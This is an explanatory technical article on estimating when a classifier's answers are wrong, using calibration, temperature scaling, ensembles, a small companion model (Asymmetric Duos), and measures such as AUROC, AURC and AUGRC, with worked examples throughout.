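# Using a small companion model to estimate when a large classifier is wrong: correctness prediction and AUROC

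## What does it mean to predict when a classifier is wrong, and why add a second network?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object, a brain scan to a type of tumour, or an exam question to one of four options. When the classifier is a neural network, each answer comes with a number that looks like the probability of being right. Correctness prediction is the task of scoring answers so that right ones score higher than wrong ones. The network's own number can serve as this score, but it often separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. One way to improve on it with little extra computation is to run a second, much smaller network on the same input and combine the two outputs.

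### From a photograph to a correctness label

Take a network that sorts animal photographs into wolf, husky and fox, and feed it one photograph. Its last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose they come out at 4.0 for wolf, 2.5 for husky and 0.5 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

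$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax gives 0.80 for wolf, 0.18 for husky and 0.02 for fox. The classifier predicts wolf, the class with the largest logit, and the usual confidence score is that class's softmax probability, 0.80. Someone who knows the animal identifies it as a husky, so the correctness label for this answer is 0; it would have been 1 if the animal were a wolf.

In real use nobody has the correctness label, so the system has to rely on the confidence score instead. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines a rule that keeps an answer if its score reaches a threshold and withholds it otherwise. (The paper labels wrong answers 1, the reverse of the convention here.) Depending on the setting, the system may then abstain, which is called selective classification, or use another source for the decision.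 *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a diagnosis that passes to a human doctor and a self-driving car that falls back on its other sensors. Operators can also watch the scores over time, since a general drop in confidence may be the earliest sign that the inputs have changed and accuracy has fallen.

The plain softmax score is surprisingly hard to beat. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established it as the reference method, but warned that the probability attached to a wrong answer is misleading in isolation. Six years later, Jaeger and colleagues compared it with more elaborate scores, and none did better across a realistic range of failures. They also found that when one logit is much larger than the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the softmax probability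 to exactly 1, so answers that should have different scores end up tied. For one network, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC (the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one) from 0.86 to 0.95.

### Calibration and separation

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. For example, of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

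Good calibration isn't enough for correctness prediction. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 photographs right and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because all 1,000 scores are tied, they give no hint as to which 200 answers are wrong. A person with time to check 200 answers could do no better than choosing them at random, which would catch about 40 of the errors. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe such predictions as perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A model can also be very badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, for example by giving 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one.

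Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested a model that behaves much like the constant model. Ferdous asked this small model, which reads images and text, to name the food in a photograph and state its confidence. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 test conditions, whether the images were clean, blurred or nearly black. On images that had been shrunk and enlarged again, the model was right 92% of the time, so its average stated confidence was close to its accuracy. But the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, the same as random guessing, while the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.95. Each condition had 100 images, so this comparison rests on only about eight errors. The exact values are therefore unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

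Two measures recur throughout this literature. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If half the answers average 95% confidence with 90% accuracy, and the other half average 65% confidence with 50% accuracy, the gaps are 5 and 15 points and the ECE is 10%. The constant model above has a perfect ECE of 0%. Grouping also hides some miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for reasons like this.

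Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, looks at the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A lower NLL is better. If the true class has probability 0.80, the NLL is 0.22. It rises to 1.7 for the husky in the example, whose probability was 0.18, and to 4.6 for a true class with probability 0.01. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model trained to answer multiple-choice questions had an average NLL of 0.003 on the questions it got right and 17.7 on those it got wrong. An NLL of 17.7 corresponds to a probability of about one in 50 million for the true answer. Unlike ECE, NLL improves with better separation, but it also depends on calibration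 and accuracy, so it doesn't measure separation alone.

### What a single multiplier can repair

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that most networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and that modern image networks tended to be more confident than accurate. Part of their explanation is that once a network gets nearly every training example right, it lowers the training NLL further by becoming more confident, and large networks have ample capacity to do this. Later results have been more mixed. For instance, two brain-scan classifiers in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) were slightly underconfident.

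The usual repair, temperature scaling, works in both directions. It multiplies every logit on every input by the same positive number, chosen to minimise NLL on labelled examples kept out of training. (Many papers divide by a "temperature" instead, which is equivalent.) With a multiplier of 0.5, the wolf photograph's logits become 2.0, 1.25 and 0.25, and the confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.61. The answer is still wolf, because multiplying by a positive number never changes which logit is largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also show that the fitting problem is convex and has a single best multiplier if the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples.

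The results are impressive for so little effort. Guo and colleagues used one multiplier to cut the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For the brain-scan classifiers, a multiplier of about 1.6 cut ECE from around 7% to 2% or less.

But the multiplier is the same for every photograph. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so scaling every gap by the same factor doesn't change how the photographs rank by confidence. With three or more classes, the ranking can change a little. For example, a photograph with logits 3, 1.2 and 1.2 has higher confidence than one with logits 3, 2 and −10 (0.75 against 0.73), but lower confidence once the logits are halved (0.55 against 0.62). Even then, the multiplier adds no information, so if the logits contain no sign that the wolf is really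 a husky, rescaling them can't reveal the mistake.

This limit appears when the inputs change. Ferdous fitted a multiplier on clean images, where it cut ECE from 9% to 0.2%. The same multiplier raised ECE from 65% to 76% on very dark images, where the model was right only 22% of the time. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports a similar problem with chest X-rays. Multipliers fitted on one dataset did not consistently improve ECE on another. Because the classifiers had been underconfident on the original dataset, the multipliers raised confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones.

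### Deep ensembles and their price

New evidence about an input has to come from outside those logits. For most of the past decade the standard source has been more networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training one architecture several times, five by default, and averaging the predicted probabilities. Each training run starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. (Some later work averages the logits instead.)

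Suppose a second network gives the husky photograph 0.25 for wolf and 0.70 for husky. Averaging these with the original 0.80 and 0.18 lowers the probability of wolf to about 0.53. On an easy photograph where both networks give 0.95 to the same class, the average stays at 0.95. So averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree and preserves it where they agree, which one shared multiplier cannot do.

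Ensembles were appealing partly because they repeat the training a team already knows how to run. The main alternative, the Bayesian neural network, learns a distribution over weights instead of a single setting, which requires substantial changes to training. Ovadia and colleagues later compared the leading methods on images, text and advertising data while making the test inputs less and less like the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. To check whether size explained the result, the team also trained single image networks with twice as many filters. Under medium to heavy distortion, these did no better than the ordinary ones.

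Ensembles are poorly suited to today's large models, most obviously because they multiply the computation required. ConvNeXt-Base, a widely used image classifier, needs about 15 billion arithmetic operations per image. Two copies need 30 billion and five need 75 billion, and training computation and memory grow in proportion. If a single model already strains the available hardware, even a two-member ensemble may not be feasible.

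The members also turn out too alike. Few teams now train a large network from scratch. Most download one that somebody else has pre-trained on a huge general dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own task. Providers usually release only one copy of each model, as *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out, so every member of the ensemble starts from the same weights and stays close to them. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy along a straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks. It hardly dipped, which suggests that the two are variations on one solution. Five networks fine-tuned from a single pre-trained copy reached 62.2% accuracy on a scene-recognition task, against 64.7% for five with separate pre-training. On an easier ten-class task the gap was only 0.2 points. These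 figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the confidence scores.

Akturk and colleagues evaluated the probabilities themselves on a set of science exam questions. Their fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language model had an NLL of 2.08. Adding a second fine-tuned copy doubled the computation and lowered the NLL to 1.68. Temperature scaling the single model lowered it to 0.50 with almost no extra computation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ensemble, because its output was not temperature-scaled. Still, combining two copies of an overconfident model left most of the overconfidence in place.

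### A much smaller companion

*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) argued that if fine-tuning supplies so little variety, the variety has to come from pre-training. One source it tried was pre-trained networks of different sizes. If an ensemble's members can differ in size, they don't all have to use a lot of compute.

*Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) keeps the added compute small by pairing one large model with a single, much smaller companion. The companion has its own pre-training and is fine-tuned separately on the same task. The method then combines the two models' logits in a weighted sum, with two learned weights. The companion never trains on the large model's mistakes, unlike an older kind of helper network that learns to predict a particular classifier's failures, such as the one in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022).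 In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, that helper was among the methods that failed to beat plain softmax overall.

The price of a companion is its computation ratio:

$$\text{computation ratio} = \frac{\text{companion's operations per input}}{\text{large model's operations per input}}$$

In one pair that Zhou and colleagues describe, ConvNeXt-Base is joined to a small network that needs 1.6 billion operations per image, for a ratio of about 0.11. A ratio of 0 means the large model alone, and a ratio of 1 means as much computation as a two-member ensemble. The main language-model pair of Akturk and colleagues has a ratio of about 0.22. The ratio counts only arithmetic, not the memory the companion occupies or the work of fine-tuning it, and the actual delay depends on the hardware.

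The small network in the ConvNeXt pair classifies 79.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 84.1% for the large one, so it is not obvious that its output should help at all. Zhou and colleagues first apply temperature scaling to all their fine-tuned models, and adding a companion after that barely changes the ECE. If the companion improves the confidence scores, the benefit has to show in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

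## What does AUROC measure when it is applied to confidence?

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that carries no information about correctness has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

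### Moving a threshold through ten photographs

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets seven right. Its confidence is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 for the correct answers, and 0.85, 0.65 and 0.50 for the wrong ones. Now set a threshold and accept every answer whose score reaches it. As the threshold falls, the answers come in one at a time, starting with the most confident:

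| Answers accepted | Lowest score accepted | That answer is | Share of correct answers accepted | Share of wrong answers accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 1/7 | 0/3 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | correct | 2/7 | 0/3 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | correct | 3/7 | 0/3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.85 | wrong | 3/7 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.80 | correct | 4/7 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.70 | correct | 5/7 | 1/3 | 16.7% |
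| 7 | 0.65 | wrong | 5/7 | 2/3 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.60 | correct | 6/7 | 2/3 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | correct | 7/7 | 2/3 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.50 | wrong | 7/7 | 3/3 | 30% |

The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers accepted (vertical) against the share of wrong answers accepted (horizontal). It starts at the bottom left, where no answers are accepted. With seven correct answers and three wrong ones, each correct answer accepted moves the curve up by 1/7, and each wrong answer accepted moves it right by 1/3. A good score ranks most of the correct answers above the wrong ones, so its curve climbs steeply at first.

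Only the moves to the right add area. The wrong answer at 0.85 adds a column 1/3 wide and 3/7 high, because three of the seven correct answers are already in. The one at 0.65 adds a column 5/7 high, and the one at 0.50 a column of full height. The total is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{3}{7} + \frac{5}{7} + \frac{7}{7}\right) = \frac{15}{21} \approx 0.714$$

The same sum counts pairs. Three wrong answers and seven correct ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.85 has three correct answers above it, the one at 0.65 has five and the one at 0.50 has all seven, so 15 of the 21 pairs are in the right order. This works for any set of scores. If $s_i$ are the scores of the $n_c$ correct answers and $t_j$ those of the $n_w$ wrong ones, then

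$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \sum_{j=1}^{n_w} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j] \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The half for ties also comes from the curve. When a correct and a wrong answer share a score, they enter together, the curve moves diagonally, and half of the small rectangle lies beneath it.

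Psychologists have long measured how well people judge their own knowledge with a statistic called gamma, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*). Without ties, gamma is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For the ten photographs, gamma is (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43.

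### Only the order counts

The pair formula depends only on which of two scores is larger, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged. If the ten scores were squared, halved or replaced by their logarithms, 15 of the 21 pairs would still be in order. The scores don't have to be probabilities, or come from the classifier that gave the answers. Galil and colleagues define a confidence score broadly enough to include the output of a separate model that has no influence on the answers.

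This also means AUROC can't detect miscalibration. Dividing all ten scores by ten would make the classifier severely underconfident, but its AUROC would still be 0.714.

Some methods that improve calibration make the ranking worse, because they create ties. Histogram binning, for example, sorts answers into groups by confidence and replaces each score with its group's accuracy. The ten photographs can be split into the five most confident and the five least confident. Four of the top five answers are correct, so all five get 0.8, and three of the bottom five are correct, so those all get 0.6. The ECE falls from 4.9% to zero. But the wrong answer that had 0.85 now ties with four correct answers, and the other two wrong answers each tie with three. The pairs add up to 13 instead of 15, and AUROC falls from 0.714 to 0.619.

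The same thing happens on real data. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of histogram binning was the best calibration method overall, but it lowered AUROC in most cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against binning for selective classification because it creates ties, and choosing among tied answers amounts to choosing at random. Rounding can also create ties. In the benchmark where Jaeger and colleagues found ties from 32-bit rounding, storing one network's logits in 16 bits to save disk space had a worse effect. Rounding affected 92% of the network's answers, and its AUROC fell to 0.69, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic.

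Temperature scaling can reorder some inputs when there are three or more classes, so it can change AUROC slightly. Findings differ somewhat on how much this matters. Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that it raised AUROC for most of them. Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three networks that sort small images into 100 classes. It improved ECE for all three but left ranking quality largely unchanged. Averaging five networks improved the ranking most.

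The direction of the correction may explain part of the difference. In Galil and colleagues' results, the classifiers whose AUROC rose were mostly underconfident ones, whose logits the fitted multiplier enlarged. Overconfident classifiers, whose logits it shrank, tended to lose a little. Still, the effect is large enough that a fair test of a companion model should compare it with a large model that has already had temperature scaling. Otherwise some of the apparent benefit could come from rescaling alone.

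### What happens above a threshold

A hospital or company that uses a classifier picks a confidence threshold, accepts the answers above it and sends the rest elsewhere, rather than drawing random pairs of answers, as in the definition of AUROC. It cares about coverage, which is the share of inputs whose answers it accepts, and the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

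One way to combine coverage and accuracy is to fix the required accuracy and report the largest coverage that achieves it. For the ten photographs, a required accuracy of 90% allows 30% coverage, because the fourth answer is wrong and accuracy never gets back to 90% after it. A requirement of 80% allows 60% coverage, where five of six accepted answers are correct, and a requirement of 75% allows 90% coverage. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as coverage grows. It is 75% at 40% coverage but 83% at 60%, so you have to check every level instead of stopping at the first failure. The threshold has to come from separate labelled data, because one picked on the test answers will look better than it is.

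This measure can rank classifiers very differently from overall accuracy. Galil and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and the smaller ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet was more accurate over all photographs, but its accuracy did not exceed 95% at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM stayed above 95% at every coverage below half. The best network in their study reached 99% accuracy on its most confident 47% of photographs.

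A few very confident mistakes are enough to cause this. If the wrong answer at 0.85 had scored 0.995 instead, it would be accepted first. Three more pairs would be out of order, and AUROC would drop to 0.571. The effect on coverage would be much more severe. Accuracy would be at most 83% at any coverage, so a user who needs 90% could not use the classifier.

AUROC averages over all pairs, including pairs of answers that no sensible threshold would accept. It therefore says little about any particular threshold, as a benchmark from October 2026 shows. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and return a probability for each. Every model answered the same 1,273 medical exam questions with four options each. Four of them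 illustrate the problem:

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | AUROC (95% interval) | Answers with probability ≥ 0.90 | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 (0.759–0.808) | 199 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 0.865 (0.839–0.889) | 1,042 | 77 | 7.4% |
| Clef | 84.8% | 0.865 (0.837–0.890) | 832 | 28 | 3.4% |
| JEV 1.13 | 88.3% | 0.901 (0.880–0.920) | 877 | 15 | 1.7% |

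Kev 4B has the lowest AUROC of the four models, meaning it ranks its answers worst, but its answers with a probability of at least 0.90 are wrong less than half as often as Mercury Decide's. Mercury Decide and Clef have the same AUROC and almost the same accuracy, but their error rates above 0.90 also differ by a factor of two.

However, Kev 4B's error rate covers only the 16% of questions to which it gave a probability of 0.90 or more, against 82% for Mercury Decide. Kev 4B got only 862 questions right in total, so if it had to answer 1,042 questions, as Mercury Decide did at 0.90 or more, at least 180 answers would be wrong, an error rate of 17% or more. Kev 4B's 3.0% is also imprecise because it comes from only six errors. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, against 6.0% to 9.1% for Mercury Decide. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

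Much of the disagreement comes from calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. Similar probabilities can correspond to different accuracy in different models. JEV's answers above 0.90 had an average probability of 0.982 and were right 98.3% of the time, while those of another model, Solar Decide, averaged 0.979 and were right only 89.2% of the time. Stretching or compressing a model's probabilities would move answers across the 0.90 line without changing its AUROC. Comparing models at equal coverage removes this problem because the ranking alone then determines which answers are kept.

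### AURC and its critics

A single number can also cover every threshold while staying close to the error rates that users see. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, and AURC is the area under it. Lower is better. For the ten photographs, AURC is the average of the last column of the first table:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{10}\left(0 + 0 + 0 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{7} + \frac{2}{8} + \frac{2}{9} + \frac{3}{10}\right) \approx 0.167$$

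A random ranking would average 0.30, the overall error rate. Even a perfect ranking, with the three wrong answers last, would score 0.065, because the system has to accept those answers at full coverage. Researchers sometimes subtract this best possible value and report the rest (0.103 here) as "excess AURC". Rabanser and Papernot study the gap from a perfect ranking at each coverage level. They note that part of it may be impossible to remove, since some inputs are ambiguous and no score can predict which of them the classifier will get wrong.

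Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2022 that AURC should be the main measure for this field, because many methods for improving confidence also change the classifier, so each method is scored on a different set of mistakes. A method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to spot. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC reveals this problem but doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other. AURC combines them, since it falls both when the classifier makes fewer mistakes and when the confidence score ranks those mistakes lower.

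In one example, a helper network trained to predict a classifier's failures had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the classifier switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On the data with 100 classes, AURC (lower is better) was 0.067 for dropout and 0.073 for the helper, so a user would have met fewer undetected mistakes with dropout.

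AURC's drawback is that you can't tell from a better score what improved. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so an investor could use it to avoid every bad trade. Model B's AUROC is 1 and Model A's is 0.5, yet Model A has the better (lower) AURC, 0.05 against about 0.23. AURC is reasonable for comparing how many mistakes models make across all levels of coverage, but not for comparing how informative their confidence is, which is what matters for correctness prediction.

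Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, raise a different objection. (The group includes Jaeger and others who had recommended AURC two years before.) They accept that a measure should combine accuracy and ranking, but show that AURC combines them badly. With $N$ answers in order of confidence, a wrong answer in position $r$ adds

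$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

to AURC. With ten answers, a mistake in first place adds 0.293 and a mistake in last place adds 0.010. The contribution drops very quickly at the top of the list, so one or two confident mistakes can decide the result.

AURC can therefore be better for a system with both lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Suppose two classifiers each label ten photographs, and each classifier's answers are ranked from most to least confident. One makes three mistakes, in positions 1, 9 and 10. The other makes four, in positions 4 to 7. The first has higher accuracy (70% against 60%) and higher AUROC (0.667 against 0.5), but its AURC is worse (0.324 against 0.307, where lower is better) because its most confident answer is wrong.

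Traub and colleagues found a real case, on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where one scoring method had a better AURC than another with both higher accuracy and a better ranking. Only a handful of confident mistakes, out of the better method's 446 mistakes, caused this result. The researchers checked those photographs and found ambiguous images and wrong labels, so AURC may partly measure errors in the test data.

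Their replacement is AUGRC, the area under the *generalized* risk-coverage curve. Instead of the error rate among accepted answers, it uses the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. One mistake among four accepted answers counts as 25% in AURC, but as one photograph in ten, or 10%, in AUGRC. A mistake's contribution now falls in a straight line from the top of the ranking to the bottom. For right-or-wrong answers, the area depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

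$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

For the original ten photographs, AUGRC is 0.286 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.045, or 0.105. AUGRC is the chance that a randomly chosen answer is wrong and gets accepted when the score of another randomly chosen answer is the threshold. The paper instead equates AUGRC with the chance that two random answers are either both wrong, or one right and one wrong with the wrong one scored higher. By the formula, that chance is twice the AUGRC, or 0.21 here. In the comparison of the classifiers with three and four mistakes, AUGRC is 0.115 and 0.20 respectively, which ranks them the same way as accuracy and AUROC do.

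The choice of measure affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six datasets, and the top three methods changed on five of them when AUGRC replaced AURC. Random variation in the test data doesn't seem to explain this, since the rankings by each measure were mostly stable when they resampled the data 500 times.

AURC gives heavy weight to confident mistakes, and whether this is a flaw depends partly on the use. An operator who plans to accept only the most confident few percent of answers has good reason to worry about a mistake at the top of the ranking. But that operator would do better to report the error rate at the planned coverage than an average over all coverage levels.

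If a companion model changes only the confidence scores and not the answers, accuracy stays constant. The formula for AUGRC then implies that AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises, so both measures rank confidence scores in the same order. At 80% accuracy, a gain of 0.01 in AUROC lowers AUGRC by 0.0016. AURC can still rank the scores differently.

### How precise is an AUROC?

An AUROC from a finite test is an estimate, and it is often less precise than the size of the test suggests. A test with 1,000 answers may contain tens of thousands of pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each wrong answer appears in hundreds of them. For the ten photographs, AUROC is the average of three numbers, one for each wrong answer: 3/7, 5/7 and 7/7. If the wrong answer at 0.85 had scored 0.52, its number would have been 7/7 and the AUROC would have been 0.905 instead of 0.714.

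In general the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}}$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is how much wrong answers vary in the share of correct answers above them, and $\sigma_c$ is how much correct answers vary in the share of wrong answers below them. A good classifier makes few mistakes, so $n_w$ is small and its term dominates. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.8 and a test has 990 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. A common approximation puts the standard error at about 0.05. Adding 9,000 more correct answers hardly changes it. A test of 1,000 answers with 100 wrong ones has a standard error of about 0.02. More accurate classifiers therefore need larger tests, and a report of an AUROC should state the number of mistakes behind it. (For a model that is usually wrong, the correct answers are the scarce ones.)

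The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without a formula. It treats the test answers as a stand-in for the population and draws a new set of the same size from them with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the AUROC on the new set. Freyer and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each medical model and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. They drew correct and wrong answers separately, so every set had the same number of each as the original. Their intervals extend about 0.02 to 0.03 on either side of the estimate, with between 137 and 411 wrong answers per model.

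A paired bootstrap is better than these intervals for judging whether a new score beats an old one on the same answers. It repeatedly draws a sample of the answers, calculates both AUROCs on it, and records the difference. This difference is usually more stable than either AUROC alone, because some mistakes are hard for any score to detect, and a test that happens to contain many of them lowers both AUROCs. If almost all the differences are above zero, the improvement is unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be in the test.

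Suppose a new score for the ten photographs lowers one wrong answer from 0.85 to 0.58 and changes nothing else. Three more pairs are in order, and AUROC rises from 0.714 to 0.857, but the whole gain comes from one photograph. When the bootstrap draws three wrong answers with replacement, it leaves out that photograph 30% of the time. The two scores then have the same AUROC, so a gain of zero is well within the range of chance.

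Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used a paired bootstrap on a larger scale. They asked three language models 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets and compared two ways to estimate confidence in each answer. The first-token method measures how concentrated the model's probability is on one option for the first word (or part of a word) of its answer. The sampling method takes more computation because the model answers ten more times, and it measures how often those answers agree in meaning. The first-token method had the higher AUROC in all six combinations of model and question set, but the difference was significant in only three. For instance, a lead of 0.887 to 0.874 had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that the first-token method did not have the higher AUROC in about 8% of the resampled tests.

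Gabriel and Wang also compared the cheap method with a version of the agreement score that requires the same wording. Over these twelve comparisons, every lead of 0.021 or more was significant at the 5% level, and no lead of 0.016 or less was. The tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. So with about 1,000 questions, an improvement of one or two hundredths in AUROC is hard to distinguish from chance. They chose not to use more questions because precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions, so doubling it would have doubled the cost and narrowed each interval by about 0.007.

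Both kinds of bootstrap resample the questions, so they show how much the result depends on the test set, but not how much it would change if someone retrained the networks with different random starting weights. Measuring the effect of retraining requires repeated training runs. For example, Traub and colleagues averaged their results over five runs on most of their datasets before comparing the methods.

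## How can a small network's output be turned into confidence in a large network's answer?

A small network can contribute to a confidence score in two ways. In an Asymmetric Duo, the companion classifies the same input as the large model, and its logits raise or lower the confidence in the large model's answer. An error detector trains on examples of the large model's right and wrong answers, and outputs one number for how far to trust each new answer, rather than a class. ConfidNet (2019) is a well-known error detector for images.

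### Adding two sets of logits

A duo needs two ordinary classifiers for the same list of classes. Zhou and colleagues take both from public libraries of pre-trained networks and fine-tune each one separately, first the last layer and then the whole network. (For ImageNet they skip this step, because the downloaded networks already cover its thousand classes.) They then run both networks on labelled photographs kept out of training, save the logits, and combine them class by class with two weights:

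$$z^{\text{duo}}_k = a\, z^{\text{large}}_k + b\, z^{\text{comp}}_k, \qquad a, b \ge 0$$

Zhou and colleagues call the weights temperatures, which is confusing because a temperature normally divides the logits and these multiply them. The softmax turns the combined logits into probabilities $p_k$ as usual, and the best weights are the pair that gives the lowest NLL on the $n$ held-out photographs:

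$$(a, b) = \arg\min_{a,b \ge 0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The networks are fixed at this stage, so the fit takes only seconds. It also needs little data because it sets only two numbers. Zhou and colleagues set aside 5% of the ImageNet test images for the fit. For Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, they reused the 15% of images (about 4,600) on which they had already tuned the learning rate.

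These photographs should come from outside the training set. If the large model classifies every training photograph correctly, raising $a$ always lowers the NLL, so the fit has no solution. Even if the large model makes a few mistakes on the training set, the companion's output can do little to improve the fit, and $b$ comes out too small.

Multiplying both weights by the same number amounts to temperature scaling of the sum, which mainly affects calibration. The ratio between the weights determines how much the companion counts, which can change the ranking of answers. Zhou and colleagues fit the scale and the ratio together instead of calibrating each network and then averaging. They cite Rahaman and Thiery, who found that ordinary ensembles give better probabilities when calibration happens during or after the combination rather than before it.

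### A three-class example

Suppose the large model gives a photograph the logits (3, 2, 0). On their own, these give class 1 a probability of 0.705. Now add a companion with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$. The result depends on the companion's logits:

| Companion's logits | Combined logits | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No companion | (3, 2, 0) | 0.705 |
| (0.5, 2.5, 0), favours class 2 | (3.15, 2.75, 0) | 0.584 |
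| (2.5, 0.5, 0), favours class 1 | (3.75, 2.15, 0) | 0.816 |
| (1, 1, 1), favours no class | (3.3, 2.3, 0.3) | 0.705 |
| (0.5, 0, 2.5), favours class 3 | (3.15, 2, 0.75) | 0.711 |

The gaps between logits explain these numbers. The large model's logit for class 1 is 1 higher than its logit for class 2. In the second row, the companion's logit for class 1 is 2 lower than its logit for class 2, which counts as 0.6 after weighting, so the combined gap falls to 0.4. Class 1 is then $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times as probable as class 2, down from 2.7 times for the large model alone. The companion that agrees with the large model increases the gap to 1.6 and the ratio to about 5.

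If the large model produces the same logits for two photographs, it alone has to give them the same confidence, but the duo can give one 0.584 and the other 0.816. These changes in confidence improve AUROC if the companion tends to disagree with the large model on the photographs that the large model gets wrong.

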